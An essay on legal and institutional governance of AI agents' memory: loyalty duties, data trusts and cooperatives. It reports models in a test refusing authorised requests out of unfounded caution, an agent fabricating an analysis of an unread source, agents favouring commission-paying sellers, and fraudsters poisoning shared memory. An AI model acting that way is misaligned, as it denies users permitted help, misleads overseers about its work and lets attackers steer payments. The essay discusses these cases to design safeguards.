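| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model's overall judgment | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
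| Gave the user a chance to confirm and correct errors | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Kept sellers' payments from influencing the choice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

In the failures Greenwood highlights, the model was too cautious. It refused requests it had authority to carry out, citing doubts about authorization that nothing in the scenario justified. An agent that won't book any hotel is useless to Priya, even if it never takes a commission.

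The check on sellers' payments matters most for her booking, but it applied to only three scenarios. An agent that favored partners half the time would pass all three about one time in eight. Greenwood picked the scenarios by hand and hasn't measured how much the language model's judgments vary between runs. He describes the pass rates as properties of this set of scenarios, not as broad proof that agents are loyal.

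The test also measures whether a model follows a loyal contract, not whether the company is loyal. The provider's software could remove the $425 room from the search results before the model saw them. The model would then choose the best remaining offer and pass the test. A regulator would have to test the whole product, changing only which hotel pays a commission. It should run the test on a new account and again on one with months of memory, to see whether the product treats past bookings with partners as the user's preferences.

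### When a user's wish is dangerous

Loyalty doesn't always mean doing what the user asks. Suppose Tom, who has lost a lot of money gambling, gives his agent two conflicting instructions. In January, he tells it never to deposit more than $50 a week with betting sites. At 2 a.m. one night in June, he tells it to delete its record of that limit and deposit $2,000.

Warner's draft forbids an agent to act against the user's directions or cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm. An agent could probably satisfy both rules by refusing to make the deposit. But the draft covers "any" foreseeable harm and doesn't let users waive the duty. Read literally, it could stop an agent from buying cigarettes for an adult who asked for them. The FTC would need to interpret harm more narrowly to keep agents from supervising their users' lives.

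A better rule would let users set limits that they can loosen only after a delay. Tom could choose a 24-hour wait in January, and the agent would hold him to it in June. Persistent memory makes this possible because it preserves his decision in his own words, with the date. The agent would enforce Tom's judgment about gambling instead of the provider's.

Inferred memories shouldn't have this power. If an agent concludes from Tom's receipts that he drinks too much, it might mention this once, but it shouldn't refuse to order wine. People also change. Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, whom Goodman quotes, warn that a shopping agent trained on someone's past behavior could become "a machine for freezing the self". Even an honest provider could hold its users to tastes they have outgrown, so ordinary preferences should be easy to change and expire if nobody confirms them.

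The duty of loyalty needs a firmer limit when other people are in danger. Suppose that after a bitter separation, Maya asks her agent when Daniel will next be at the hospital so that she can confront him there. The agent can probably infer the day from the Tuesdays she used to keep free. A duty owed only to Maya gives the provider no reason to refuse. Traditional fiduciaries' duties have limits. Lawyers can't help clients commit crimes or fraud, and the American Bar Association's model rules let them reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

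Warner's draft has no similar exception for people like Daniel. It lets platforms shut out agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud or malicious activity and requires federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' mistakes and misuse. Congress should add that loyalty never requires a provider to help a user seriously harm someone else. Providers should also have to refuse when an agent's memory makes the danger clear, as it would if Maya had recently threatened Daniel in a chat.

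Strict loyalty could interfere with safety oversight too. A provider might detect fraud by searching many customers' memories for the same false bank account number. The draft would let it use each customer's data only as reasonably necessary for that customer's service. The provider could argue that the search helps keep user data secure, which the draft also requires, but it shouldn't have to rely on that argument. The law should expressly allow narrow safety searches and require providers to log them, so that providers can't use safety as an excuse to read everything.

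The draft's rule on records creates the opposite problem, because an agent doesn't have to give the user any action records that the user has told it to delete. That protects privacy in ordinary cases, but it seems to assume that users can erase the log whenever they like. If Maya had used the agent to track Daniel, she could tell it to delete the evidence, and a loyal provider might feel bound to comply. A provider that knows of a credible report of harm should have to keep the relevant records, even if its customer caused the harm.

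## Should an independent trustee hold the memory?

An independent trustee would have less reason than a provider to misuse a user's memory, because it wouldn't earn hotel commissions or sell advertising. It should hold the rights over its members' memory but leave the records in separate stores, since one large collection would attract thieves. There is little evidence yet that this would work. The best-documented data trust managed data about bicycle journeys, which is far simpler than an agent's memory.

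### How a trust works

Suppose a father gives a lawyer $20,000 to hold for his daughter's education. The father is the settlor, the person who sets up the trust and its terms. The lawyer is the trustee, who legally holds the money and decides how to use it within those terms. The daughter is the beneficiary, and the money is the trust property. If the lawyer spends it on a car, she can ask a court to replace him and make him repay it. If the lawyer goes bankrupt, his creditors can't take the trust money.

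Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), propose a similar arrangement for personal data. People would pool their legal rights over their data and appoint an independent trustee to exercise them. Applied to an agent's memory, the roles would be:

| Role | Who or what would fill it |
| --- | --- |
| Settlor | The user, who joins and accepts the trust's terms |
| Trustee | An independent professional or company with no stake in the agent |
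| Beneficiary | The same user, and perhaps other people the records describe |
| Trust property | Rights to obtain, move and delete records, and to decide which agents read them |
| Supervisor | A court, which can make the trustee explain its decisions, compensate members or step down |

The trustee can charge for its work but can't otherwise profit from the trust. Like Khan and Pozen, Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that a company can be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, so they rule out the provider as trustee. They also stress that if a member complains, the trustee has to prove that it acted loyally, prudently and openly. That would help a user who can't see what happened to her records, but it applies only to the trustee's conduct, so Priya would still have to prove that her agent's provider steered her to the more expensive hotel.

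Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims. One might share data freely with medical researchers, another might seek the highest payments, and a third might share as little as possible. People could switch trusts when their priorities changed. They would no longer need to read every company's terms, because their trustee would already have negotiated for them. They could tell each company which trust they belonged to.

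This requires secure storage, trusts that are easy to set up, and strong rights to move and erase data. Pooling can make those rights easier to use but doesn't extend them. If European law doesn't entitle Maya to a structured file of her agent's inferences, her trustee can't demand one either. The law also usually gives companies a month to answer a data request, while Delacroix and Lawrence want trustees to get access within milliseconds through a direct connection.

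They worry that only people who already understand the risks would join. As one remedy, they consider enrolling everyone else in a publicly funded default trust with an easy way to opt out, much as some countries enroll workers in pensions. They urge caution about this, and agent memory calls for even more caution because few people would want an organization they had never heard of to control their therapy notes.

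### Can a trustee hold rights over memory?

A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a UK organization that promotes data sharing, concluded in 2019 that data is "not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". English courts' reluctance to treat information as property supports this view. A legal trust requires property, so if the report is right, nobody can hold data in trust, however loyally they manage it.

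Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds rights, not the information itself. When a law firm keeps its clients' money in a bank account, it has a right to payment from the bank, which it holds in trust. English law even allows trusts over some rights that their holder can't transfer.

This reply works well for rights under a contract. A trustee that opens an account with a storage company can hold its rights against that company for its members, as the law firm does with its rights against the bank. No court would have to decide whether a memory such as "User is allergic to peanuts" is property.

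Rights under data-protection law are harder to hold in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence don't consider them too personal for a trust, as a license to practice dentistry would be, but they note that the GDPR doesn't provide for people to transfer their rights of access, portability and erasure to a trustee. It expressly lets people appoint a non-profit body to act for them, but only in complaints, court action and, in some countries, compensation claims. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore want new legislation. Until then, a trustee could often act as the user's representative, since the UK regulator accepts that someone with the user's authority, such as a solicitor, can make access requests. But a company could question that authority each time.

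The problem is worse in the US. *Data Types, Data Doubts, Data Trusts*, an essay in the NYU Law Review, argues that American trust law doesn't allow general data trusts. It adds that if data trusts need new legislation, lawmakers should compare them with other reforms that would also need it. This weakens one of the main attractions of trusts, that they already exist.

A contract or a company could serve many of the same purposes as a trust. For example, users could sign a contract with a non-profit that promised to manage their agents' memory loyally. According to Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust*, the ODI's lawyers suggested five possible structures, and only one was a traditional trust. But a trust would give users stronger claims against outsiders and the manager's creditors, and the trustee would owe its duties to them directly.

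Porcaro's *In Trust, Data* (2021) suggests that where the law allows a trust, it could support a strong data license that lets beneficiaries reclaim things others made from their data without permission. For agent memory, this could cover a summary that remains after a user deletes the original record, provided someone can find the summary.

### New laws for data trusts

The Isle of Man has dealt with the property problem through its Data Asset Foundations legislation. The law received Royal Assent in 2026, but by late May the government was still working on the register and detailed rules (Bacudo, 2026, *Isle of Man launches first data asset law framework*). Under the plan described in a government consultation paper (Strandskov, 2026, *Data Asset Foundation Regime*), an organization places a curated dataset in a foundation, a legal entity that can hold assets for a purpose. After an independent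 assessor has checked the dataset, full registration creates a property right in it.

The right doesn't cover raw data, and registration doesn't override data-protection law, but the right belongs to the foundation, not to the people the data describes. Strandskov also lists borrowing against data as a benefit, but users should fear this if the dataset is years of their private notes. Strandskov recognizes that data changes constantly and proposes a system for tracking versions. An agent's memory would be very hard to track this way because it can change with every conversation.

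Michael Leahy, formerly Maryland's chief information officer, starts from the opposite premise, that nobody can own facts. His draft Personal Data Trust Act would give data fiduciaries duties of loyalty, care and transparency, and require public registries of data flows and audits. It would also restrict data to "a singular, specific purpose". People whose data is in one of the trusts he describes could enforce its terms themselves. The proposal is an outline, without penalties or a procedure for choosing trustees.

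The single-purpose rule would be awkward for memory. If the purpose were "booking flights", Priya's agent couldn't use her seat preference for a train. If it were "helping Priya", the rule would restrict almost nothing. Setting a scope for each record would work better. The public registries could also expose members, because an entry showing that a therapist's agent reads someone's memory every Thursday reveals that they are in therapy. Publishing totals instead of individual entries would avoid this.

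Leahy's most useful idea for memory is to answer questions without handing over the data. Software can confirm that someone was born before a certain date without revealing their birthday. In the same way, a memory store could confirm to a hotel's agent that a room is within Priya's budget without revealing that the budget is $500. The hotel's agent could still work out the figure by asking about $400, then $600, then $500, so the store would have to limit the number of questions.

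### What the pilots did

The term "data trust" covers projects with little in common. Porcaro traces it to a 2004 paper and calls it a "catch-all brand", while Lau, Wong and Penner (2020) date its first appearance to around 2016. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* proposes a National Data Trust for health records, in which the government and the NHS would own most of the shares and industry investors would also hold some. In a true trust, by contrast, a trustee holds something for beneficiaries or a stated purpose, and a court will enforce the terms.

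| Project | People and data | Legal form | Funding or sponsor | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three ODI pilots, 2018–19 | Wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich | Studies of whether a data trust would help | UK government | Reported strong demand and called for more pilots |
| Brixham, from 2022 | Residents of a Devon fishing town | Community pilot | Data Trusts Initiative | Still under way in early 2023 |
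| Born in Scotland, from 2022 | Families in a pilot birth study | Study of how a trust might work | Data Trusts Initiative | Research on opportunities and challenges |
| General Practice Data Trust | Patients' medical records in England | Study of a possible charitable trust | Data Trusts Initiative | Research on why patients refused to share records |
| LifeCycle, 2023–24 | Journeys of 296 Jersey cyclists | Trust under Jersey law | Digital Jersey and the island's data regulator | Five reports, which two public bodies used |
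| Roberta, from 2025 | 25 patients helping to design a trust for pregnancy-loss data | Planned Jersey trust | University Hospital Southampton | Cleared by an ethics committee in January 2026 |

The ODI pilots lasted about four months (DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts*). Afterwards, the ODI's chief executive, Jeni Tennison, said people still needed to learn how to monitor, audit and regulate data trusts (UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*).

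The Data Trusts Initiative, based in Cambridge, wanted to put the theory into practice. A donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation supported its research and pilots, according to *Data Trusts Initiative*, a page from the Cambridge machine-learning group ML@CL. Gardner (2022) announced the Brixham and Born in Scotland pilots, and the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists another, the General Practice Data Trust.

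The medical-records project responded to a failure in England. In May 2021 the authorities announced a system that would assume patients agreed to share their records unless they opted out. More than a million people quickly opted out, and the authorities paused the plan, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*. The pilot studied why people had opted out and whether a charitable trust could address their concerns. This is useful research about trust in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't test how a trustee would manage anyone's records.

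LifeCycle went further. Digital Jersey's *Jersey Data Trusts* (2023) describes it as the first data trust to use a legally valid trust structure, and says earlier ones relied on contracts or companies. Digital Jersey has an interest in that claim because it promotes the island's technology industry. A company called LifeCycle (Trustee) Ltd held the data, the trust firm Icecap ran that company, and a second firm, JTC, had a legal duty to enforce the trust's purposes.

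In Jersey's LifeCycle data trust, cyclists borrowed bike lights that recorded their journeys, including braking and swerving. The cyclists chose when to log their journeys. The trustee commissioned five reports on topics such as popular routes and dangerous junctions, and agreed when Jersey's infrastructure department and the Parish of St Helier asked to use them. After 21 months the trust closed as planned, and the trustee deleted the raw data on individuals. These details come from Digital Jersey's *LifeCycle Data Trust* (2024), which counts 296 cyclists. Digital Jersey's *LifeCycle data trust* gives 500, and Digital Jersey's *Jersey continues to break new ground through innovative data trust concept* (2025) gives 650.

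This shows that a professional trustee can collect data, consider requests for it and close down in an orderly way. But only two public bodies were involved, and they wanted maps that combined many people's journeys. An agent needs one person's exact records, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

LifeCycle's legal form would also need to change. It was a purpose trust, set up to encourage cycling and make it safer, so it needed a separate enforcer. Users of agents should be beneficiaries with the right to enforce the terms themselves, because a firm they didn't choose might miss some mistakes.

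Roberta will be a better test because it concerns intimate data from phone apps. An outdated record can hurt badly, as when some of these apps keep sending notifications after a pregnancy has ended. In August 2025 Digital Jersey expected the trust to start collecting data within a year, with JTC as trustee. The Health Research Authority's *Roberta Project* describes an earlier stage, in which 25 patients attend four workshops to design a blueprint. The research team, quoted by the University of Southampton (2025), says it "ultimately" wants to develop a trust.

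The gap between the idea and the practice extends beyond these projects. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran data trusts and similar projects or worked on related topics. Many projects performed some of a data trust's functions, but performing all of them was still difficult.

### How a trustee would manage agents' memory

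Suppose Maya, Priya and the owner of the small design firm join a trust with 40,000 members. Each member's records sit in a separate encrypted store, and the trustee controls which agents can read them.

The trustee can't consider every hotel booking, so it sets rules in advance and software applies them. An agent that books travel can read seat preferences and check whether a price is within the member's budget. No agent can read therapy notes unless the member approves it at the time. Each provider must sign a contract before it gets access, which forbids it to train on the records, keep them after the task or use them to favor sellers that pay commission. Priya could never negotiate such a contract alone. The largest providers might ignore a group of 40,000 too, but a smaller company could accept the terms to win customers.

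When Priya wants to try a new shopping agent, the trustee checks which company runs it and tests it on invented accounts before giving it access to hers. At first the agent can read only harmless records and can't write any. The trustee repeats the tests after major updates, because an agent may behave differently on a new model. These checks take time, and the trustee may be too cautious because it might have to defend its approval in court. If approval took six weeks, Priya would probably paste her preferences into the agent herself. Quick provisional access to low-risk records would make that less tempting.

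Harmful requests can be hard for a trustee to refuse. If Maya wants to confront Daniel at the hospital, her agent might ask for her old calendar entries to work out which day he goes. In the trustee's software, that looks like an ordinary request, so the trustee would need a warning, perhaps from Daniel or from a provider that had seen Maya's threats. The trustee also owes loyalty to Maya, so the trust's terms must allow it to refuse.

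Two of Delacroix and Lawrence's suggestions could help Daniel. They want trustees to check that the data people contribute is theirs to give, and Maya couldn't easily claim that Daniel's diagnosis is hers. They also suggest that people could put their genetic data in trust for their relatives' benefit. A memory trust could similarly make Daniel a beneficiary of the records about him, and the trustee would then have to treat him and Maya impartially. But beneficiaries can often ask a trustee what it holds for them, so the terms would have to keep Daniel from reading Maya's plans to leave him.

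A safety inspection might begin when the design firm reports that its agent paid the wrong account. The trustee would check that the inspector has legal authority, preserve the record containing the account number but suspend its use, and release only the material related to the payment.

If the trustee can't tell whether its duty to the firm requires it to resist, it can ask a court for directions. The terms could also expressly allow the trustee to search all 40,000 members' records for the same account number and warn anyone at risk.

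The trustee is a good custodian for this evidence because it didn't build the agent or make the payment, but its own logs would show only that the agent had read the account number. The provider would have the instructions the model received and the record of what the model did next. The trustee's contract should therefore require the provider to keep those logs and produce them after a reported loss.

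Members also have to be able to leave. If Priya moves to another trust, her old trustee should send the new one her records with their sources and dates, cancel every agent's access, and ask providers to delete what they kept. Then it should delete its own copy, except anything a court has ordered it to keep. Records she shares with her family are harder to separate, and Delacroix and Lawrence leave each trust to decide how. A sensible rule would give Priya a copy of the family calendar without deleting it for everyone else. LifeCycle faced few of these questions because all its members left on the same day.

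### Cost, delay and breaches

LifeCycle had 296 cyclists and involved 14 organizations, including a trustee, an enforcer, legal advisers, a data host and security specialists. Some of that work came from setting up a trust for the first time, and a second trust could reuse the documents. But a trustee for agent memory would need more staff to test agents and handle emergencies at night. If it spent $3 million a year, it would have to charge each member $300 with 10,000 members, or $3 with a million.

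Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the public should pay for trustees, as it often does for doctors. Public funding would let poorer people join, though a government that paid the trustee might expect easier access to the records. Commissions from providers would be the worst way to fund trustees, since they would recreate the conflict of interest that trusts are meant to remove.

Some of the delay a trustee adds is deliberate. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts in 2020* predicts that data trusts will add considerable friction to data sharing and says the challenge is to work out where that friction is worthwhile. For agents, it is worthwhile before a new company reads a member's health records, but not before a known agent books an aisle seat.

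Trusts are pushed to grow so they can spread their costs, and a larger trust is a better target for attackers. On the Isle of Man, organizations reported 200 personal data breaches in 2025–26, up from 152 the year before, while the number of people affected rose from 4,918 to about 31,600 (Darbyshire (2026), in *Sharp rise in personal data breaches on the Isle of Man*). The regulator's report attributes this to a rise in cyber incidents, which can affect many people at once. On a small island, one large incident could account for much of the increase, but a breach at a memory trust would also affect many people at once.

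A trust also adds a place where memory can leak, because the provider still sees every record its agent reads. Delacroix and Lawrence offer a way to reduce the danger, in which the data stays where it is, even in a container the member controls, and the trustee only exercises rights over it. A thief who broke into one store would then get only one person's memory. The main target would be the system that grants access, since someone who controlled it could approve a fake agent for all 40,000 members. The trustee could require two employees to approve each new agent and limit how many members' records an agent can open in an hour.

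If only members' devices can decrypt the records, the trustee can't look for a false account number or copy evidence for an inspector without the member's help. One compromise is to encrypt the contents but let the trustee read labels, such as a record's source and whether it can trigger a payment. For emergencies, the trustee and an independent body could each hold half of a recovery key, so that neither could decrypt the records alone.

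### Who supervises the trustee?

Courts can supervise trustees, but usually only after someone brings a case. Members may not know anything is wrong, and a trustee that loses their records might be unable to compensate them. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and a regulator should set their training and code of conduct.

Jersey already has part of such a system. Its financial regulator licenses the firms that acted as LifeCycle's administrator and enforcer, and the trustee had to register with the information commissioner. But the commissioner's office also helped lead the pilot, so it was supervising a project it wanted to succeed. JTC, the enforcer for LifeCycle, is due to be the trustee for Roberta. Nothing suggests that either body behaved improperly, but where only a few firms do this work, a firm that checks a trustee may later want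 that trustee's business.

Financial regulators have more experience with missing money than with software, and a trustee's accounts won't show that an agent has slowly learned to favor certain sellers. Memory trusts would need technical auditors whom the trustee can't choose or dismiss, and who can test the access rules with fictitious members. The trustee should publish how many agents it approved and refused, how quickly it decided, and how often it let inspectors in. Members could then compare trusts before joining, and would have some warning when they should leave.

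## Should users govern memory together through a cooperative?

Users should govern some aspects of memory together, mainly the lessons their agents learn about the outside world and the terms on which providers can read members' records. They shouldn't vote on one another's private records. A cooperative could get better terms from providers than any user could alone. But it needs safeguards against low turnout, because otherwise a few organized members could change what everyone's agents do.

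### What members own and decide

A cooperative belongs to the people who use it. Each member normally has one vote, however much money or data they put in, whereas shareholders in an ordinary company usually have one vote per share. Members elect a board, which hires staff and makes decisions between elections. If the cooperative earns more than it spends, the members can use the surplus to lower their fees, improve the service or pay themselves.

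*Data Cooperatives* (2025) describes cooperatives in which people contribute personal data voluntarily, control its use collectively and share the benefits. Members still own their own data, and the cooperative manages it under rules they set. For an agent's memory, this should mean that a member who leaves can take her records with her, and that the cooperative can't keep them as an asset.

Like a trustee, a cooperative can be independent of the provider, but its members have a different kind of power.

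| | Beneficiary of a trust | Member of a cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets policy | The trustee, within the trust's terms | The elected board, with member votes on major questions |
| Removing whoever is in charge | Usually requires a court and a good reason | Requires enough votes |
| Use of any surplus | Follows the trust's terms | Members decide |
| Main danger | A trustee who ignores what beneficiaries want | A majority that ignores everyone else |

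Board members usually owe their duties to the cooperative as a whole, not to each member. If Priya loses a properly run vote about her memory, she may have no legal complaint. A memory cooperative should therefore also promise each member the loyalty a trustee would owe her.

### The case for bargaining as a group

Divya Siddarth, a political economist, makes the bargaining argument in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). She says people who produce data have almost no say in how companies use it, while a few powerful organizations profit from it. She wants cooperatives to negotiate who can view, store, use or buy the data, and to return some of the benefits to members. She also thinks rights over data should be collective because people create most of it together. An email, for example, involves a sender, a recipient and anyone copied in.

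In 2019, Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland of MIT made a related proposal for a cooperative that would owe fiduciary duties to its members. It would analyze their data itself and use what it learned to negotiate better services and discounts. They suggested that credit unions, which are financial cooperatives owned by their customers, could do this.

Suppose an agent costs $20 a month. If Priya threatens to leave over the provider's terms, the provider risks losing $240 a year. If all 100,000 members of a cooperative threaten to leave with her, the provider risks losing $24 million a year. Like the FTC, the cooperative could also compare many bookings to see whether an agent favors hotels that pay commission.

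The threat works only if members can leave together. They won't want to if their new agents would have to start without years of inferred memory, so the cooperative needs portable memory or its own store before it can bargain well. A provider with hundreds of millions of users might still decide that $24 million isn't worth changing its terms for, though a smaller competitor might want the business. The provider could also break up the group by offering a free year to any member who accepts its standard terms.

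### What EU law requires

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 defines data cooperatives in law. Their members can be individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized companies, so Priya and the design firm could join the same one. A cooperative's main aims must include helping members exercise their rights over data, discussing which uses would best serve them, and negotiating terms before they agree to share anything.

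The act treats these services as a kind of data intermediation, which connects people who have data with those who want to use it. An intermediary must notify a public authority before it starts but doesn't need approval. If it serves individuals, it must act in their best interest when helping them exercise their rights, for example by explaining a proposed use before they consent. The act's introductory text calls this a fiduciary duty.

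A cooperative that negotiated with providers and controlled their access to members' memory would probably fit this definition. One that only rented out storage probably wouldn't, because the act excludes cloud storage that merely gives people the technical means to share data. Pooling lessons is a harder problem because the act lets intermediaries use the data only to make it available to data users, and turning members' experiences into new shared records could count as another use.

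The Digital Omnibus would loosen these rules. The European Commission's original proposal, published by the Council of the EU, makes registration voluntary, keeps the best-interest duty only as a condition of registering, and drops the definition of data cooperative services. *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission's written replies to member states, explains that the definition has "no function any more" and that intermediaries saw the mandatory rules as a "straitjacket", and mentions the low number of registrations.

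Member states revised the proposal in a June compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It restored three conditions that the Commission had left out, but only for intermediaries that register: fair access, an activity log and adequate security for non-personal data.

| | Data Governance Act | Compromise text, June 2026 |
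| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must follow the rules | Every data intermediary | Only those that choose to register |
| Acting in people's best interest | Required when serving individuals | A condition of registration |
| Other business activities | Intermediation needs a separate legal entity | Added services need a functionally separate unit, except at small firms |
| Log of activity | Required | A condition of registration |
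| Access to stored data after insolvency | Required | Not among the conditions |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension or closure | Orders to comply, then loss of the label and registration |

None of this is law yet, and the current act applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree. The Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February and then negotiate with the Council.

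EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that mandatory registration was meant to put enforceable obligations behind the trust label. It has a point, since a cooperative that never registered would escape the act's best-interest duty. Some members of the European Parliament share the concern. A draft opinion for its legal affairs committee (2026) proposes stronger safeguards on intermediaries' transparency, security and secondary uses of data. A joint draft report by two other committees also adds rules on intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

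But the looser rules could help a memory cooperative in one way, by letting an intermediary offer added services that members explicitly request. These might include turning members' experiences into shared lessons.

Another part of the Council's position could weaken members' bargaining power. According to Rudl, it would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, although people could still object. A cooperative could file objections for all its members at once.

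### Three data cooperatives

MIDATA, founded in Zurich in 2015, lets people store health and other personal data and decide project by project whether to share it with researchers. The onlineinfo.ch company listing *MIDATA Genossenschaft* showed it as active in June 2026. Its stated purpose is non-profit. It aims to turn many account holders into members, but it also offers accounts to non-members, so people can entrust it with their data without having a vote. A memory cooperative could do the same to attract users, but its elected board would then govern many people who couldn't vote it out.

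Salus Coop, a health-data cooperative from Barcelona, wrote a common license for people who donate data to research. The license limits use of the data to health research by non-profit institutions, requires them to share their results, and lets donors withdraw. As in MIDATA, each person decides whether to contribute. A similar arrangement would suit agent memory. The group would set minimum terms for providers, and each member would choose which records to share. There is little public data on either cooperative's membership, income or voting, so it's hard to judge how democratic they are in practice.

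Driver's Seat, a cooperative, began in the US in 2019. Its app collected data from ride-hail and delivery drivers and showed them how to earn more, and the cooperative sold data to local and state governments, according to the DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) reports that drivers used the app for free and that governments bought aggregate data and insights. The cooperative also had philanthropic support, including an award described in the Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* and backing from the Rockefeller Foundation.

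That mix of income doesn't seem to have been enough. The cooperative's Platform Co-op Directory entry, last updated in March 2024, gives its stage of development as "Reflection and introspection" and lists finding funding as one of its challenges. The entry lists 10 members and 10 workers, so it may cover only the people running the cooperative, not the drivers who used its app.

All three cooperatives show that people will pool data for a specific purpose, such as medical research or higher pay. None had to handle hundreds of requests a day for one person's records, and neither did the data trust pilots.

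### What should members pool?

Maya's records about Daniel's illness would not help 100,000 strangers and could do great harm if they spread. The same goes for Priya's budget and Tom's gambling limit. Members may want the cooperative to negotiate how providers treat such intimate records, but the records should stay in separate stores.

Lessons about the outside world, by contrast, can help other members. If Priya's agent finds that a hotel chain adds a $35 fee on the last page of its booking form, every member's agent could use the warning. The design firm's agent learned from a costly mistake to phone a supplier on a known number before paying into a new account, and it could contribute that procedure. Pan and colleagues' memory groups would let people share records like these, but someone still has to decide which ones the group's agents should follow.

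Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) address that decision in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They separate each agent's private memory from a shared memory of durable lessons, and keep archives and temporary project notes apart from both. An agent's memory is private by default, and a record moves into shared memory only if it matters to other agents and passes a review. They describe four ways to choose those records, and a cooperative could use different ones for different kinds of lesson.

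| How records get in | Where a cooperative might use it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents save whatever seems useful | A member's private notes | Plausible errors persist |
| Software tests a measurable result | The date format a website accepts | Records pass the test without being helpful |
| Software applies principles that people wrote | Rejecting records that name a person | The principles miss a case |
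| A person or committee approves each one | Advice on when to trust an email about money | Approval is slow, biased or beyond the approver's knowledge |

Their evidence comes from one group of agents already running. Before the group had a review process, three false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit. Nobody counted the correct entries, so the error rate is unknown. Even after review began, an agent made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator responded with a shared principle that agents should abstain when they don't know something.

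These cases illustrate the process but don't show that it works better than the alternatives. A single operator approved all eight principles in force. Cuadros and colleagues leave open what should happen when several approvers disagree, as they normally would in a cooperative.

### From Priya's hotel to everyone's agent

To propose the lesson about the hotel fee, Priya's agent drafts a record without her name, travel dates or budget. She can turn such proposals off or limit them to certain subjects. The draft goes to reviewers, and no other agent can read it yet.

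The reviewers need evidence, so they might check the booking form themselves and ask whether other members have paid the fee. A competing hotel could have joined the cooperative to spread a false warning, so the accused hotel should have a way to reply. Reviewers also have to be careful about apparent confirmation, because 50 agents that report the fee after reading the shared warning may only be repeating it.

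Someone with explicit authority must approve a record before the cooperative adopts it. A trained employee could approve the hotel warning, but an elected committee should decide on lessons that change how agents make payments. Members should vote on broad questions, such as whether to pool any lessons drawn from health records. Each adopted record should show the evidence for it, who approved it and which version it replaced. Cuadros and colleagues also want rejected proposals to remain open to inspection, which would help members notice if a committee kept turning down complaints about one company.

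If the hotel drops its fee in May, the reviewers withdraw the warning. Cuadros and colleagues recommend marking the old record as superseded instead of erasing it, so that people can learn from the mistake. Agents would load only the new version. Keeping the old record could conflict with Priya's right to erase her data if the record includes her receipt. The cooperative should store the evidence separately, delete the receipt when she asks, and check whether the lesson still has enough support. Withdrawal must also cover any summaries agents made from the warning, just as rollback does.

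A bad shared record can do far more damage than a bad private one. If a fraudster got a false account number into shared memory and 500 member firms each lost $8,200, as the design firm did, the total would be $4.1 million. Cuadros and colleagues warn that too much sharing leads to correlated mistakes and makes specialized agents more alike.

Shared memory should therefore never contain payment details, only procedures for checking them. The cooperative could release each new lesson to 1,000 agents for a week before giving it to all 100,000. Any employee on duty should be able to suspend a record immediately, but adopting one should require more than one person. A suspension should lapse after a few days unless the committee confirms it, so that employees can't use suspensions to overrule the members.

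### When 1,501 votes decide for 100,000 people

If 3% of 100,000 members vote, 1,501 of the 3,000 votes are a majority. That is about 1.5% of the membership. If joining costs $10, a provider that wanted weaker rules could sign up 1,501 supporters for $15,010.

Turnout varies widely in practice. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 of its roughly one billion users voted, or less than 0.1%. Most voted against the changes, but Facebook adopted them anyway and abolished the votes. In 2022, more than a quarter of the members of Migros, a Swiss supermarket cooperative, voted on whether its stores should sell alcohol.

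The Migros question was easy to understand and affected a shop that many members visited every week. A ballot on how long providers may keep inferred records would be more like Facebook's. Neither organization is a data cooperative, so we can't use these figures to predict turnout in a memory cooperative, but they are some reason to ask members about a few important questions instead of every rule.

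A minimum turnout wouldn't solve the problem. Facebook's was so high that it made voting pointless, and a lower one would let opponents block a popular change by not voting. Large cooperatives rely on representatives for most decisions. Migros' *Annual Report 2025* shows that its Zurich cooperative alone had 337,506 members and its own council, and that Migros' Assembly of Delegates met twice that year. A memory cooperative could also choose 200 members by lot and pay them to study a difficult proposal. Requiring new members to wait six months before voting would make a sudden takeover harder.

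Agents could raise turnout by explaining the ballot or voting as members instruct. But a provider whose contract terms were on the ballot could influence how its agent explained them, so the cooperative should supply its own summary and require members to confirm their votes outside the agent.

### Protecting people who lose the vote

Even with high turnout, members could vote for lessons that harm a minority. Suppose the cooperative adopts a lesson that agents can book hotels faster by skipping the accessibility questions. This might help 98,000 members and leave the other 2,000, who use wheelchairs, with rooms they can't enter. The lesson needs a narrower scope, and a member's own stated needs should always override shared memory. Reviewers should test each proposal on the accounts of fictitious members with unusual needs before the cooperative adopts it.

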